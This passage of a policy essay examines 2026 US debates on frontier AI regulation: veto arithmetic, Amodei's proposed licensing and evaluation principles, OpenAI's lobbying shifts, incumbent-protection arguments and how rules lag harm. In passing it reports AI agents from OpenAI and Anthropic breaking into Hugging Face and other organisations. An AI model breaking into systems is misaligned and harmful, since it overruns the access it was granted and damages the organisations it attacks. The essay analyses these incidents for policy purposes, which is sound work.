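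Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the president wants light regulation and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

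### Developers who ask for rules

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe them as follows:

1. Developers would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. A government agency or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
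3. Evaluators with access like an employee's would work inside the companies.
4. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors.
5. If a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds before its safeguards caught up, the government could block its training or use.

These rules would cover dangers inside a company, which a law about sales would miss. Amodei would also let states set stricter rules and leave companies liable for harm even when they had complied. Casar thinks the plan is too weak because it would slow the development of uncontrollable AI instead of banning it.

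OpenAI changed its position during 2026. In June, Sam Altman urged lawmakers to reject a system of approvals before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). In its blueprint that month, the company proposed mandatory federal evaluation but said that evaluators should not "approve or block deployments" (thezvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). It also asked Congress to override state laws on the same risks.

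In September, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked for binding rules that included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). A gate could stop a release, but only if the law sets out what happens when a model fails the evaluation. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

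### The lobbying record

In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that in September 2026 the company endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against. Brockman was a leading donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

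Anthropic's record is better but mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to drop the part of their AI bill that let the attorney general sue a developer over careless safety practices before any harm had occurred, and they largely did. That change brought the bill closer to the precedents, in which the law responds after people are hurt. Anthropic later said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

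Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* made a more basic criticism early in 2026. Amodei expected extremely powerful AI within a year or two, yet wanted disclosure laws first and binding ones later. SB 53 had come almost three years after ChatGPT launched. If Congress took as long to respond to Mythos Preview, which Amodei treats as proof that the danger is real, a binding law would arrive in February 2029. Amodei has since asked for binding rules, so he now seems to accept much of this criticism.

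A developer risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass. It can support strict rules to look responsible and rely on the president to veto them. Following a proposed rule voluntarily is better evidence of sincerity, but Anthropic's own trial of a waiting period will last 14 days, much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for everyone.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Critics close to the White House say that OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation because it would burden smaller competitors. Fixed costs do favour large firms. If audits cost $10 million a year, they would take 0.05 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $20 billion, and 10 per cent if it were $100 million.

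But NDTV reports that OpenAI wants the rules to cover only the few companies building the most powerful models, and to leave open models unrestricted. This answers most of the objection, since a small company would be exempt until it reached the frontier. A threshold based only on computing power would cover smaller companies as costs fell. SB 53 avoids this by reserving its main duties for developers with large revenues.

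Earlier industries also asked for regulation that suited them. The big American meatpackers wanted federal inspection in 1906 to reassure foreign buyers, but they fought a proposal to make them pay for it, and the government paid instead. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco. The law, which rivals called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", required FDA permission for new tobacco products, let those on sale in early 2007 stay on the market, and prevented the FDA from banning cigarettes. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, but the limits still protected the ozone layer.

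A company's self-interest therefore doesn't show that a rule is bad. I think a more useful question is whether the rule could stop the company's own next product. The tobacco law left Marlboro on sale, whereas the Montreal Protocol ended an existing DuPont business. OpenAI's June blueprint would have let OpenAI release a model that failed its evaluation. Amodei's proposal could stop Anthropic's next model, so it would be much harder to dismiss as protection for incumbents if Congress enacted it as written.

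### Three meanings of harm

For harm to individual users and citizens, AI rules have come after the harm, as they did with earlier technologies. California regulated companion chatbots in October 2025, about 20 months after the death of Megan Garcia's son, which she blames on a companion chatbot. In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using risk-scoring software that contributed to false fraud accusations against thousands of families. EU requirements for such high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, about 14 years later.

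For break-ins by AI agents, the first rules broke the pattern by coming before the first known harm, but they did not prevent the break-ins. When Anthropic's models began breaching other organisations in April 2026, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for eight months and SB 53 for three. The EU could not enforce its duties until 2 August, three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 mostly defines critical incidents by death, injury or catastrophic damage, so that attack may not have qualified as one.

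No AI catastrophe has yet killed thousands of people or put AI beyond human control, so any rule against one comes before the harm. Governments have broken the pattern of regulating after harm, but only on disclosure. The EU's AI Act became law 15 months after leading researchers and executives publicly warned of extinction from AI in May 2023, a short interval by historical standards.

Only the EU has a statute written for AI that lets officials withdraw a dangerous frontier model, and it applies mainly to models on the European market. The American government got Claude Fable 5 switched off in June 2026, but it used export controls, much as the FDA had to rely on the word "elixir" in 1937. No federal statute written for AI would let the government stop an American company from training a model that the company could not control.
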